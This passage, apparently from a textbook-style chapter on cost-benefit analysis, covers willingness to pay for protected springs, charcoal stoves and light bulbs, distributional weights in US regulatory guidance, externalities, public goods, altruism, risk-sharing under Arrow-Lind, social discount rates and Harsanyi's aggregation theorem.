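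Most families had several water sources to choose from, and some walked further to reach a protected spring. Kremer and colleagues analysed these choices with the logit model. Protection added 0.51 to the utility of a source, and each minute of the round trip subtracted 0.055. Because families report walking times inaccurately, distance appears to matter less than it does, so the researchers raised the reduction per minute to 0.145. A typical family would then walk 0.51/0.145 ≈ 3.5 extra minutes per trip for protected water. In a version of the model that lets preferences differ between families, the average value of protection is 32.4 eight-hour working days a year.

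To convert days into money, the researchers asked some respondents how many extra minutes they would walk for a protected spring and how much they would pay for one. The answers implied that a day of their time was worth about 8.8 cents, or 7 per cent of the local farm wage. At that rate, households valued protection at an average of $2.96 a year.

Protection prevented about 3.2 cases of child diarrhoea per household a year, so families were paying at most 89 cents for each case prevented. If deaths from diarrhoea fell in the same proportion as cases, families were paying at most $23.68 to avert each disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. These are upper limits because families may also have been paying for clearer water. Health planners in poor countries often accept costs of $100 or $150 per DALY averted.

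The size of this gap depends heavily on the value of time. Valuing time at a quarter of the farm wage gives $83.61 per DALY. By the same arithmetic, about 30 per cent of the wage gives $100 and about 45 per cent gives $150. Researchers commonly use values between 25 and 50 per cent, but Kremer and colleagues consider even a quarter too high, since the women and children who fetch water earn much less than the average worker. They are more confident that families would pay little than they are in the exact figures.

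Asking people directly gave higher values than their walking choices did. Respondents' rankings of their water sources implied a value of $4.96 a year, and their stated willingness to pay was $17.64. The stated amounts depended on the figure interviewers mentioned first, averaging $23.91 among people first asked about 500 shillings and $12.62 among those first asked about 250. People with a settled figure in mind would not have been swayed so easily, so the walking choices are better evidence.

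The gap between families' and planners' valuations affects how many springs are protected. Building and maintaining a protected spring costs $1,305 over 15 years in present value, or about $4 a year for each of the 31 households that typically use it. The average household would pay only $2.96. In Kremer and colleagues' simulations, a planner who accepts the families' valuations protects 29 per cent of springs, mostly those with many users, while one who values a DALY at $125 protects 74 per cent.

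### Why families might pay so little

One explanation is poverty. Kremer and colleagues point to a model by Robert Hall and Charles Jones in which the value of a year of life rises roughly with the square of consumption. Adjusted for local living standards, the model predicts that preventing a death is worth between $477 and $1,603 to these families, a range that includes the spring study's upper limit of $769.

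Poverty can explain the $769 figure only if the value of an extra dollar falls quickly as people get richer. The model's results imply that consumption per head in Kenya was about a fiftieth of the American level. If what people would pay rose in proportion to income, as with the labourer and the doctor, an American value of $3 million would become $60,000 in Kenya, nearly 80 times $769.

Even if poverty fully explains why households would pay so little, it does not justify protecting more springs. At $125 per DALY, a planner would spend up to about $15.60 a year on protection for a household that values it at $2.96, and the household would rather have the money. A high marginal utility of income is a reason to help these families, but cash would help them more than spring protection unless something besides poverty lowers what they would pay.

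Families may not know how much protecting a spring improves health. A child who used to have five bouts of diarrhoea a year might now have four, and parents could easily miss the difference. Families were also poor judges of how contaminated a particular source was. But those with an extra year's experience of a protected spring valued it about as much as those without, and people who said that dirty water causes diarrhoea were no more likely to choose protected water. These findings count against simple ignorance as the explanation, though a year may be too short to notice a small change in a child's health, and people can know that dirty water causes diarrhoea without knowing how much a given spring would reduce it.

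Parents may also put less value on preventing their children's diarrhoea than planners do. Families would walk slightly less far for each extra child under three, although we might expect them to walk further if concern for small children drove their choice of spring. Walking is more of a burden when they have small children to look after. Families with more small children had a somewhat stronger preference for protected water, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data don't settle how much weight parents give to their children's health.

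In the formula, poverty raises m and poor information makes c positive. If parents undervalue their children's health, their willingness to pay leaves out some of the benefit to the children, who pay nothing themselves. We would have to add that benefit to the sum separately, and giving the parents money or information might not secure it.

### What a loan changes

A family may value something at far more than its price and still be unable to buy it. Berkouwer and Dean (2022), in *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies*, studied this with a charcoal stove in Nairobi. The stove cost $40 in shops and cut charcoal spending by 39 per cent, saving $237 over two years, or about two months' income for the average respondent.

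Each of about 1,000 households named the most it would pay for a stove, and then a price came up at random. The household could buy the stove at that price only if the price was no higher than the sum it had named. This gives people a reason to answer truthfully, because they could miss a stove at an acceptable price by naming too little or have to overpay by naming too much.

Households offered $12 for the stove on average, an amount they would recover in about five weeks through savings on charcoal. An analyst might infer that they hardly cared about money beyond the next month, or that they didn't understand the savings. Berkouwer and Dean tested whether households misunderstood the savings by sending some of them text messages about their charcoal spending and having them work out how much they would save in a year and how they could spend that money. These households offered no more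 than the others.

Other households, offered a three-month loan at 1.16 per cent interest a month, were willing to pay $25 on average, roughly what the stove would save them while the loan lasted. Berkouwer and Dean had announced the sale a month in advance and given households without the loan an extra 12 hours to pay, so having cash at home that day did not explain all of the difference. Many households could not easily borrow elsewhere. More than a third had sought a loan in the past year and been refused, and the median amount households could borrow at short notice was $10.

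For a household that cannot borrow, m depends on how badly it needs cash on the day it pays. If the household judged its circumstances correctly when it chose to pay at most $12, a dollar today is worth about 20 times as much to it as a dollar spread over the next two years. An analyst who estimated m from the household's annual income would therefore undervalue the stove. It would be simpler to count the fuel savings directly, as money the household will receive later.

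Some of the loan's effect may come from a mistake. The loan raised willingness to pay by $4 less when Berkouwer and Dean reminded households of the repayments. If the reminder corrected an oversight, c is −$4 for the households that didn't get it, and their willingness to pay should be about $21 instead of $25. Both amounts are far below $237, but we can't tell from a three-month loan what households would pay if they could borrow for the stove's whole life.

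Credit could also affect the spring results, even though those families spent time walking rather than money. A family short of cash might offer very little money to save an hour of work, and the researchers would then assign its time a low dollar value. The 32.4 days a year are closer to what families gave up than the $2.96.

### Measuring a mistake

Estimating c requires evidence of what people would choose without the mistake. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) obtained such evidence for American buyers of light bulbs in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*. Compact fluorescent bulbs used a quarter of the electricity of traditional ones and lasted much longer, saving about $40 over their rated life. Yet in 2010 they filled only 28 per cent of the household sockets that could take them.

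In an online experiment, a nationally representative sample chose between fluorescent and traditional light bulbs at a range of prices. A random group then received information about the bulbs' running costs, and everyone chose again. Before the information, people would have paid $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb than for the traditional one. The information raised what they would pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2.30 on average.

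So the measured mistake was much smaller than the savings seemed to imply. An analyst who assumed the bulb was worth an extra $40 to every buyer would have set c at about $37. But most of the difference remained after people learned the facts, and many still preferred traditional bulbs.

The right subsidy depends on the average mistake among people who are close to switching, because nobody else will change what they buy. Suppose a fluorescent bulb costs $3 more than a traditional one. Ann would pay $1 extra for it now, and $4 extra if she understood the savings. Ben dislikes its light, so he would now take it only if it were $2 cheaper than the traditional bulb, but he would pay 30 cents extra if he understood the savings. With a $3 subsidy, Ann switches and gets $4 of benefit from a bulb that costs $3 more to supply, a net gain of $1, while Ben still buys the traditional bulb. A ban on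 traditional bulbs would also produce Ann's $1 gain, but Ben would have to pay $3 extra for something worth 30 cents extra to him, leaving the two of them $1.70 worse off in total.

Allcott and Taubinsky reached a similar conclusion. They put the best subsidy at about $3 and found that poor information and inattention alone could not justify a ban. They left out pollution, which could change the answer. Their calculation also assumes that the information gave every participant a full understanding and affected their choices in no other way. Allcott and Taubinsky call this perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. The true mistake was larger than they estimated if some participants still didn't understand, and smaller if some chose the efficient bulb to please the experimenters.

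A second experiment, in the shops of a large home-improvement chain, found no significant effect of information on what customers bought. An effect of more than about five percentage points on market share was unlikely, whereas the online information had raised the share by 12 points. Shoppers may have paid less attention than the online participants, or they may already have learned about the savings in the shops, in which case a $3 subsidy would be too high.

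### The charge of paternalism

An analyst who adjusts people's willingness to pay to correct for mistakes is overruling them about their own lives if the only evidence of a mistake is that they chose differently from how the analyst would. A US government analysis estimated that efficiency standards for lighting would save consumers a net $27 billion to $64 billion over 30 years. Allcott and Taubinsky point out that if buyers were passing up savings that large, either something was wrong with the market or the analysis had left out something buyers disliked about the bulbs.

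The charge is much weaker when the correction comes from people's own informed choices. Ann wants to save money and doesn't know that the bulb would do so, so adding $3 to her payment serves her aims. Leaving out the $3 would treat her ignorance as one of her values. Unlike a ban, a subsidy also leaves Ben free to refuse. Someone who doubts that even informed choices are good evidence of welfare won't accept this defence, but they have no reason to trust uncorrected payments either.

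The correction must also fit the people it is applied to. Viscusi, an economist who reviewed draft US government guidance on cost-benefit analysis in 2023, recommended a "behavioral transfer test" for applying findings from behavioural economics. The light-bulb experiments show that an effect measured online may be much weaker in a shop.

Kremer and colleagues call the planner who values a DALY at $125 "paternalistic", but only for convenience, and they list several reasons a planner might use the higher figure. If families underestimate the health benefits, the planner is correcting a mistake, as with Ann. If parents give their children too little weight, the planner is overruling them for the children's sake, which is not paternalism in the usual sense. The planner is fully paternalistic only if they think well-informed adults should spend more on their own health and less on other things.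 PROGRESA's ranking, which seemed to give consumption more weight than the families did, may have been paternalistic in this way.

The first two reasons could justify protecting more than 29 per cent of springs, but the study did not measure how much families underestimated the benefits or how much weight parents gave their children. Without that evidence, $125 is the planners' own standard rather than a corrected version of what families want.

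### Distributional weights in official guidance

In 2023 the US government let its agencies adjust for income in cost-benefit analysis. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to assess proposed regulations, and OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) gave them the option of multiplying each group's gains and losses by

weight = (group's median income / national median income)^(−1.4).

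This is the marginal utility of income with ε = 1.4, scaled so that a dollar for the median household counts as one dollar. Everyone's wellbeing gets the same weight. The table shows the results for a national median of $75,000, close to the actual figure at the time.

| Household income | How much $1 counts |
|---|---|
| $25,000 | $4.66 |
| $50,000 | $1.76 |
| $75,000 | $1.00 |
| $200,000 | $0.25 |
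| $400,000 | $0.10 |

Suppose a rule would bring $1 million in benefits to households with incomes of $200,000 a year and impose $500,000 in costs on households with incomes of $50,000. The unweighted benefits are twice the costs, but weighting by income reduces the benefits to about $250,000 and raises the costs to about $880,000, so the rule fails the cost-benefit test.

OMB exempted reductions in the risk of death from the weights. Agencies already apply the same value of a statistical life to everyone, although poorer people would generally pay less to reduce a risk. If people would pay in proportion to their income, using a single value has the same effect as applying logarithmic weights. Multiplying that value by 4.66 for a poor household would adjust for income twice.

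The weights can be hard to apply because analysts often know only how many of the people affected fall into each income bracket. For a bracket from $20,000 to $50,000, the weight at the midpoint is 2.9, but the average weight is 3.3 if people are spread evenly across it. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) recommends using data on individual households where possible, and counting income after taxes and benefits. It also caps the weights at 5 and 0.2 so that effects on the very poor don't dominate the result, though these limits are admittedly arbitrary. The report's author worked on a 2024 Food and Drug Administration analysis that was the first of its kind to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

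Viscusi recommended that OMB abandon the weights. One objection to them, from Hendren, is that the tax system may help the same people more cheaply. Suppose a flood barrier protects $1 million of property for households with incomes of $25,000 a year and costs median households $4 million. The barrier passes the weighted test, but giving low earners $1 million through the tax system would cost only about $1.15 million.

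The objection is decisive if the government would make the payment. An agency that regulates flood defences cannot change the tax code, and if Congress will not do so either, rejecting the barrier leaves the poorer households with neither the barrier nor the payment. Analysts could report the cost of an equivalent payment beside the weighted result, so that decision-makers can see whether the payment would be cheaper.

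The weights also fit badly with the rest of US policy. Under them, a dollar for a household with $25,000 counts nearly 50 times as much as a dollar for one with $400,000, whereas the 2012 tax schedule implied a ratio of only about 1.8 between the lowest and highest earners. This mismatch makes it hard to argue that US policy already expressed a value of 1.4, though it doesn't show which ratio is right.

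The weights did not last long. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the circular was issued on 9 November 2023 and applied to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directing OMB to revoke the circular and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. Britain's equivalent guidance, the Green Book, also describes distributional weighting.

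Standard American practice once again counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. Leiserson, in *Reforming regulation* (2026), argues that this makes cost-benefit analysis useless for rules on taxes and benefits, which made up about half of the major rules under White House review between 2002 and 2023. When money moves from one person to another, the gain and the loss cancel out, leaving only compliance costs to count. In 2024 the Treasury announced measures against a form of tax avoidance by large partnerships and expected them to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration later proposed reversing one of the measures, it listed only one economic effect, a $163 million saving in compliance costs. Leiserson would exempt such rules from formal cost-benefit analysis and let agencies choose a method that considers who gains and who loses.

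## How effects on others, risk and time separate individual from social value

Even a well-informed person who isn't short of money usually pays only for what a purchase does for her. In the accounting formula, the term E covers the effects that nobody's payment reflects, and for some goods E is most of the value.

### Infections, pollution and street lamps

Suppose a vaccine costs £30 to supply, and each vaccination prevents infections that other people would together pay £12 to avoid. Carla would pay £25 to protect herself. Vaccinating her is worth £37 in total, but she refuses because her own £25 benefit is less than the £30 cost. Economists call the £12 benefit to others an externality, an effect of a purchase on people who take no part in it.

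The usual remedy, which goes back to Arthur Pigou, is a subsidy equal to the externality. With £12 off the price, anyone who values her own protection at £18 or more will get vaccinated, and these are the people whose vaccination is worth at least £30 to society. Giving the vaccine away would be too large a subsidy, because someone who valued it at only £5 would accept it and the government would spend £30 to produce £17 of benefit. The subsidy should also match the next vaccination's benefit to others rather than the average benefit, because another vaccination protects few other people once nearly everyone is immune.

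A subsidy can correct a mistake and an externality together. Ben demanded a $2 discount to take a fluorescent bulb that was actually worth 30 cents more to him than a traditional one, a mistake of $2.30. Suppose each fluorescent bulb also prevented $2.70 of pollution damage, which Allcott and Taubinsky left out. The right subsidy for Ben is then $5, just enough to persuade him to buy a bulb that costs $3 more. The benefits of his switch, 30 cents to him and $2.70 to others, equal that extra cost. A ban on traditional bulbs, which left Ann and Ben $1.70 worse off between them, would now prevent $5.40 of pollution damage, for a net gain of $3.70.

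With some goods, everyone benefits from the same unit. Three households share a dark lane, and each lamp costs $60. The table shows what they would pay for each additional lamp.

| | Household A | Household B | Household C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lamp | $50 | $30 | $20 | $100 |
| Second lamp | $30 | $20 | $10 | $60 |
| Third lamp | $15 | $10 | $5 | $30 |

All three households see by the same lamp, so we should add up what they would pay for it. Paul Samuelson showed that the efficient amount of such a public good is where the sum of what everyone would pay for a little more equals the cost of a little more, which here means two lamps. If each household bought lamps as it buys bread, comparing the price only with its own benefit, the lane would stay dark.

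Theodore Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, proves that when people are selfish, a project's total willingness to pay exceeds its cost if and only if some division of the cost leaves everyone better off. The government may choose a different division. If the households split the cost of the second lamp equally, C will pay $20 for something worth $10 to it. Bergstrom quotes a warning from John Hicks, who helped found this approach, that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" who never received compensation. Failing the test is more informative than passing it. No division of the cost could make all three households better off with a third lamp, so anyone who wanted it would have to argue that it helped the right people and that cash could not help them more cheaply.

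### Caring about others' wellbeing, or only their safety

People often say they would pay to benefit others as well as themselves. In a survey that Bergstrom describes, residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, offered about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. If analysts should count such offers in full, most safety projects are worth far more than governments assume.

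Bergstrom illustrates the difficulty with a couple, Alice and Bob, who keep separate budgets and could rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. Alice values its study at $100, and Bob values its lounge at the same amount. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have their room. The benefits seem to add up to $300, so they take the flat and split the extra rent. Alice now pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, a loss of $25. Bob also loses $25, and because Alice minds his losses half as much as her own, she is worse off by another $12.50.

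The $300 figure included Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but left out her regret at his rent. If she cares about his overall wellbeing, she counts his benefits and his costs at the same rate. Her concern then multiplies both gains and losses by 1.5, so it can't turn a net loss into a net gain. The couple should take the flat only if it costs less than $200 extra, as two selfish people would.

The result changes if people care about one another's safety but not about one another's money. Suppose everyone gains equally from a safety project and pays an equal share of its cost. Let x be what each person would pay for her own safety, a the weight she gives to everyone else's safety taken together, and b the weight she gives to everyone else's money, both relative to her own. In a simplified version of a model by Beeson, Chilton and colleagues, in *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, she will support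 the project as long as the cost per person is below

x(1 + a) / (1 + b).

Take the 100,000 drivers who would each pay $20 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying.

| What each driver cares about | a | b | Most each would pay | Value of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only herself | 0 | 0 | $20 | $2.0 million |
| Others' overall wellbeing | 0.5 | 0.5 | $20 | $2.0 million |
| Others' safety, and their money half as much | 0.5 | 0.25 | $24 | $2.4 million |
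| Others' safety only | 0.5 | 0 | $30 | $3.0 million |
| Others' money only | 0 | 0.5 | $13.33 | $1.3 million |

*Altruism and the value of other people's safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) proves the general result that, within a utilitarian framework, we should count what people would pay for others' safety in full if and only if their concern for others is limited to safety. The last row shows that some kinds of concern even lower the value of safety, because people who care about their neighbours' wealth dislike seeing them taxed.

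In Bergstrom's argument, Alice's concern for Bob drops out of the calculation because it applies to his costs as well as his benefits. The economist Michael Hanemann objected that an altruistic motive for valuing something is as legitimate as any other, which is true but consistent with Bergstrom's argument.

It is less clear that a concern for others' safety alone should count. If the project costs $25 a head, every driver in the fourth row supports it, even though each would have paid at most $20 for her own protection. Someone who thinks people are better off when they get what they prefer, including what they prefer for others, should accept the $3 million, while someone who judges how well each person's own life goes should stay with $2 million. The case for counting the concern is stronger when the people at risk are children, since they have no money of their own to spend on something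 else.

Bergstrom assumes that people have already made all the gifts that would leave everyone better off. Without this assumption, a rich man who cares about a poor neighbour might gladly pay $100 for a project worth only $90 to her. The project would make both of them better off despite failing the test, although a gift of $100 would be better still. When the assumption holds, what people would pay for their own benefit shows whether to provide slightly more or less of a public good. There can still be exceptions for large changes.

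Surveys rarely make clear whose costs people should consider. Researchers have asked Americans what their household would pay for a 10 per cent increase in the number of whooping cranes. Respondents could take this to mean what they would give if the increase depended on them alone, or what tax they would accept if everyone like them had to pay it too. Altruistic people may give a much larger answer to the first question, but Bergstrom argues that cost-benefit analysis needs the answer to the second. In a follow-up to a similar wildlife survey, about 40 per cent of respondents said they wanted to do their "fair share", which sounds more like a duty than a benefit they hoped to buy.

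### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff, in his 1981 essay *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, argues that such answers don't belong in cost-benefit analysis. He admits that he fixed some traffic tickets to save $50, then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He buys drinks in disposable bottles but urges his state senator to ban them. He has no use for the Colorado squawfish but supports the law that protects it. Sagoff says that we pursue what we want for ourselves as consumers, but judge what is right for the community as citizens.

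Sagoff thinks such judgements can be correct or mistaken, so people should settle them by arguing and then voting. Economists defend efficiency by giving reasons, not by reporting how much they would pay for it, and he asks why an opponent of pollution should be treated differently. American law is sometimes consistent with his view. In 1981 the textile industry argued that a limit on cotton dust in factories cost more than it was worth. The Supreme Court ruled that the limit did not have to pass a cost-benefit test, because Congress had already decided to put workers' health first wherever that was feasible.

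Several of Sagoff's examples can be explained without a second set of values. The bottle law, for instance, is a public good like the street lamps. A person who returns his bottles when others don't goes to some trouble and makes almost no difference to the litter, but if a law makes everyone return them, he gets clean streets for the same trouble. He can therefore prefer the law to the present situation and still prefer throwing his own bottle away to returning it alone, without contradicting himself.

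The squawfish is harder to explain in this way, since Sagoff gets nothing from it however many people pay. Nyborg (1996), in *The Political Man and Contingent Valuation*, takes up John Harsanyi's suggestion that each person has two rankings, one of what is good for her and one of what she thinks is good for society. Economists can represent both as preferences. They already use the word broadly enough to cover Bonnie's promise to babysit, so it can also cover a judgement about a fish.

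Adding up the answers does pose a problem. Suppose a wetland is worth $10 to each of ten households, $100 in total. Nine answer a survey as consumers and offer $10 each. The tenth answers as a citizen who imagines the decision rests on her alone. If she thinks a dollar matters equally to everyone, she should be willing to give up $100 of her own for $100 of benefits to the community. The survey total is then $190, nearly twice what the wetland is worth. If she had assumed that all ten would pay equally, she would have said $10. Nyborg suggests that this mixture of roles may explain why a few people in such surveys offer enormous sums.

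Beeson and colleagues propose asking everyone to answer as a citizen by imagining an equal chance of being any of the people affected. In one example, a project costs £600 and benefits the poorest of three people by £300, the next by £200 and the richest by £100. An income tax would charge them 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the cost. Each values the others' gains and losses at a fifth of her own. When they know who they are, the poorest would support the project at a total cost of up to £1,000, the next up to £636 and the richest up to £333. Their tax shares of those costs are £200, £191 and £167, a total of £558, so the project fails although its benefits equal its cost. The richest person's view counts for half of the result because she pays half of the tax. If they do not know who they will be, each offers £200 and the project passes.

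Beeson and colleagues call this "one person, one vote", but they assume that an extra pound adds the same amount to everyone's wellbeing. This leaves out the main reason for worrying about the gap between rich and poor, which is that an extra pound adds more to a poor person's wellbeing than to a rich person's.

Sagoff would reject even a perfectly conducted survey of citizens. He writes that people's willingness to pay for racial segregation, however high, would not make it better. He is right that the amount people would pay is not evidence that segregation is good. But a legislature that has decided to protect a species must still choose how much to spend, and Sagoff accepts that economists can help find the cheapest way to reach a goal citizens have set.

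### Sharing a risk among many people

How much a person pays for a risky project also depends on how much of the risk she bears. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed in 1970 that, under certain conditions, a large enough community can value a project at its average return even if each member is risk-averse.

The risk premium is how much of the average return a person would give up to avoid the risk. For a small risk it is approximately ½Aσ², where σ² is the variance (the average squared distance of the outcome from its mean) and A measures how sharply her utility curve bends. If utility rises with the logarithm of income, A is 1 divided by her income.

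Now divide the project equally among n people. Each person's gains and losses are 1/n as large, so the variance she bears is σ²/n² and her premium is ½Aσ²/n². There are n such premiums, and they add up to

n × ½Aσ²/n² = ½Aσ²/n,

which approaches zero as n grows. Doubling the number of people doubles the number of premiums but cuts each one to a quarter.

Suppose a project is equally likely to return £2 million more or £2 million less than its average, and everyone has an income of £20,000. The third column applies when the project's success is unrelated to people's incomes. The fourth applies when everyone's income is £2,000 higher in years the project does well and £2,000 lower in years it does badly.

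| People sharing the project | Each person's gain or loss | Total premium, unrelated to incomes | Total premium, moving with incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £2,000 | £100,000 | £300,000 |
| 100,000 | £20 | £1,000 | £201,000 |
| 10 million | 20p | £10 | £200,010 |

Spreading the risk barely reduces the last £200,000. Each person's share of the loss becomes tiny, but it always arrives when she is already poorer. The extra harm to each person shrinks only as fast as the number of people grows, so the total barely changes. The community should value a project that pays off in bad years, such as a flood defence, at more than its average return, because its benefits arrive when people are poorer.

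In a passage quoted by Gardner (1979) in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, Arrow and Lind stress that their result depends on spreading the risk of any one investment over many people, and that it would hold for a government with a single project. An insurer instead reduces risk by holding many policies whose losses tend to balance out.

*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) concludes that the result applies only in extremely restricted circumstances. The returns on infrastructure and basic industries rise and fall with national income, as in the last column. Some risks also can't be divided among more people. If cleaner air might be worth £20 more or £20 less than expected to every person, adding people doesn't reduce the risk each one bears. Each person's premium stays at a penny, so the total for 10 million people is £100,000 instead of £10. Other risks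 fall on a small group, such as the families living below a dam, unless the government compensates them in full. Arrow and Lind avoided this problem by assuming that the government takes all of a project's benefits and pays all of its costs, which they admitted was unrealistic.

Taxes cause a further difficulty. If an irrigation scheme raises farmers' incomes, the government collects more tax from them, and the extra revenue changes everybody's tax rate or public services. A person's gain from the scheme then depends on her own income and on the state of the public finances, even if the rainfall that determines the harvest is unrelated to either. Foldes and Rees show that, apart from some implausible special cases, the proof works only if the government neither taxes the project's income nor keeps any of it to spend.

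### Saving for people who are not yet born

Governments discount future benefits to compare them with present costs. At an interest rate r, a sum X due in t years is worth X/(1 + r)^t today, because that is what we would have to invest now to have X then. At 7 per cent, 100 units due in 50 years are worth about 3.4 today, and at 3 per cent they are worth 22.8. If a rule costs 10 now and prevents 100 of damage in 50 years, its discounted benefit is therefore more than twice its cost at 3 per cent, but only about a third of its cost at 7 per cent.

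People's own spending is a poor guide to the right discount rate for society. The Nairobi households that offered $12 for a stove that would save them $237 needed cash immediately, whereas a country can usually borrow more easily than they could. Individuals may also discount distant benefits because they expect to be dead by then, but others will be alive to enjoy them, perhaps including people who haven't been born yet and so can't offer to pay.

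Stephen Marglin (1963) and Sen, in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), argued that people may want to save more together than any of them would save alone. Suppose 1,000 people can each invest a dollar that will give $2 to strangers in the future. Each of them values a dollar for a living stranger at 15 cents and a dollar for a future stranger at 10 cents. Nobody invests alone, because she would give up a dollar for something she values at 20 cents. But if they vote on a law that makes everyone invest, each voter counts her own dollar in full and the other 999 people's dollars at 15 cents each, so she values the total cost at $150.85. The future strangers get $2,000, which she values at $200, so she votes for the law.

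She would rather keep her own dollar even if everyone else obeyed the law. Sen calls this the isolation paradox, and only an enforceable agreement can solve it. In what he calls an assurance problem, people would invest willingly if they were sure that others would too. In either case, the return people demand individually overstates the return they would accept as a group. Acting alone, she would invest only if each dollar gave future strangers $10, but she would vote for the law if each dollar gave them about $1.51.

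Critics reply that the result comes from the choice of weights. People can already save for their own children, and someone who does so sensibly will continue until a dollar invested is worth just what it costs her. If that dollar gives her children $2, she must value an extra dollar for them at 50 cents. Suppose she also values a dollar for other people's children at half as much as a dollar for their parents, which makes it 7.5 cents rather than 10. The law would then bring her $1 of value through her own children and 999 × 2 × 7.5 cents = $149.85 through other people's. The total of $150.85 is exactly what the law costs her, so she has no reason to want people to save more than they already do.

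The paradox returns if the government taxes the proceeds. If her children keep only $1 of the $2 and other people's children get the rest, she will save less. An agreement that everyone save more would benefit her, because her children would also receive a share of what others saved. Marglin and Sen's argument is therefore strongest where parents can't direct the benefits of saving to their own families.

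A second reply is that future people will probably be richer. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people in 50 years will earn 2.7 times as much as we do. Someone who cared equally about the wellbeing of living and future strangers, and thought wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income, would value a dollar for a future stranger at 15/2.7 = 5.6 cents. The law would then be worth $112 to her but cost her $150.85, so she should vote against it. Doubling a dollar in 50 years is a return of only 1.4 per cent a year, less than the growth in incomes.

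Even for voters who care a great deal about the future, the value of a public project depends on where its money comes from. If the project earns 4 per cent a year and takes money from businesses that would have reinvested it at 7 per cent, each dollar leaves people in 50 years with $7 instead of $29. Some economists therefore base the discount rate on what capital earns. In *Musings on the Social Discount Rate*, Harberger and Jenkins (2015) use a weighted average of the return on investment before tax and the return that savers receive after tax.

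Britain based its discount rate on the return on capital until 2003, then switched to a rate based on how society should value consumption at different times. The standard formula for this rate is δ + εg, where δ is a deduction for delay itself, including the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the benefits, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ε is the same as in the distributional weights. With δ at 1.5 per cent, ε at 1 and g at 2 per cent, the rate is 3.5 per cent. According to HM Treasury, it falls to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5 per cent after that.

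| Official rate | 100 units due in 50 years are worth today |
|---|---|
| US rules, return on investment: 7% | 3.4 |
| US rules, consumption: 3% | 22.8 |
| US rules under the 2023 circular, since revoked: 2% | 37.2 |
| UK: 3.5%, then 3% after 30 years | 19.7 |

The British rates predate Freeman and Groom's independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), which the Treasury commissioned after several stakeholders criticised its approach. The Treasury has published the review with a formal response.

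EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that President Trump's order to bring back the 2003 version of Circular A-4 also restored its two discount rates. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, uses the higher rate to track the costs of regulations. In its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a continuing cost of $200 million that begins in 2025 counts as $187 million in 2024.

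The same government uses much lower rates to decide whether to lease or buy a building. Vought (2026), in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, set these rates, after inflation, at between 1.1 per cent for three years and 2 per cent for 30 years or more, and said that they do not apply to regulations or public investment. The rates are forecasts of what the Treasury will pay to borrow, which makes them sensible for comparing two ways of paying for the same building. They do not determine how much a government should give up now for people who will live in 50 years.

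## Combining many people's values into one social ranking

The accounting formula for social value multiplied each person's wellbeing by a weight and added up the results, but it gave no reason for adding. John Harsanyi supplied one in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the conditions of expected utility, and that society's ranking does too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, a condition economists call Pareto indifference. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

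W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant.

### Why the theorem holds

None of the conditions mentions addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where it comes from with a proof that needs little more than coin tosses. Take a society of two people, Amina and Bruno, and give each one's worst outcome a utility of 0 and each one's best a utility of 1. Let W(a, b) be society's utility when Amina's utility is a and Bruno's is b, and set W(0, 0) at 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

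- Heads gives a to Amina and b to Bruno, and tails gives them both 0.
- Heads gives a to Amina and 0 to Bruno, and tails gives 0 to Amina and b to Bruno.

Amina has an even chance of a or 0 either way, and Bruno has an even chance of b or 0. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so society must be too:

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b).

Since W(0, 0) is 0, W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). Amina is indifferent between getting a utility of a for certain and having a probability a of her best outcome. If Bruno gets 0 in both cases, society is indifferent too, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). W(1, 0) is Amina's weight. The same steps give Bruno's weight, so society's utility is the weighted sum of Amina's and Bruno's utilities.

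This proof assumes that any outcome for Amina can occur alongside any outcome for Bruno. Harsanyi relied on the same assumption but did not state it until 1992. The theorem still holds without it, but more than one set of weights may then fit. Pareto indifference also allows negative weights. To rule them out, we must also assume that society prefers an option if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

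Amina and Bruno don't care which coin toss they face, but an egalitarian may prefer the first, because with it they do well or badly together, whereas the second always leaves one of them with nothing. An egalitarian with this preference would reject the condition that society must be indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to a different condition, independence. If there is one dose of a medicine, and giving it to Amina is exactly as good as giving it to Bruno, independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Amina, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

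### What fixes the weights

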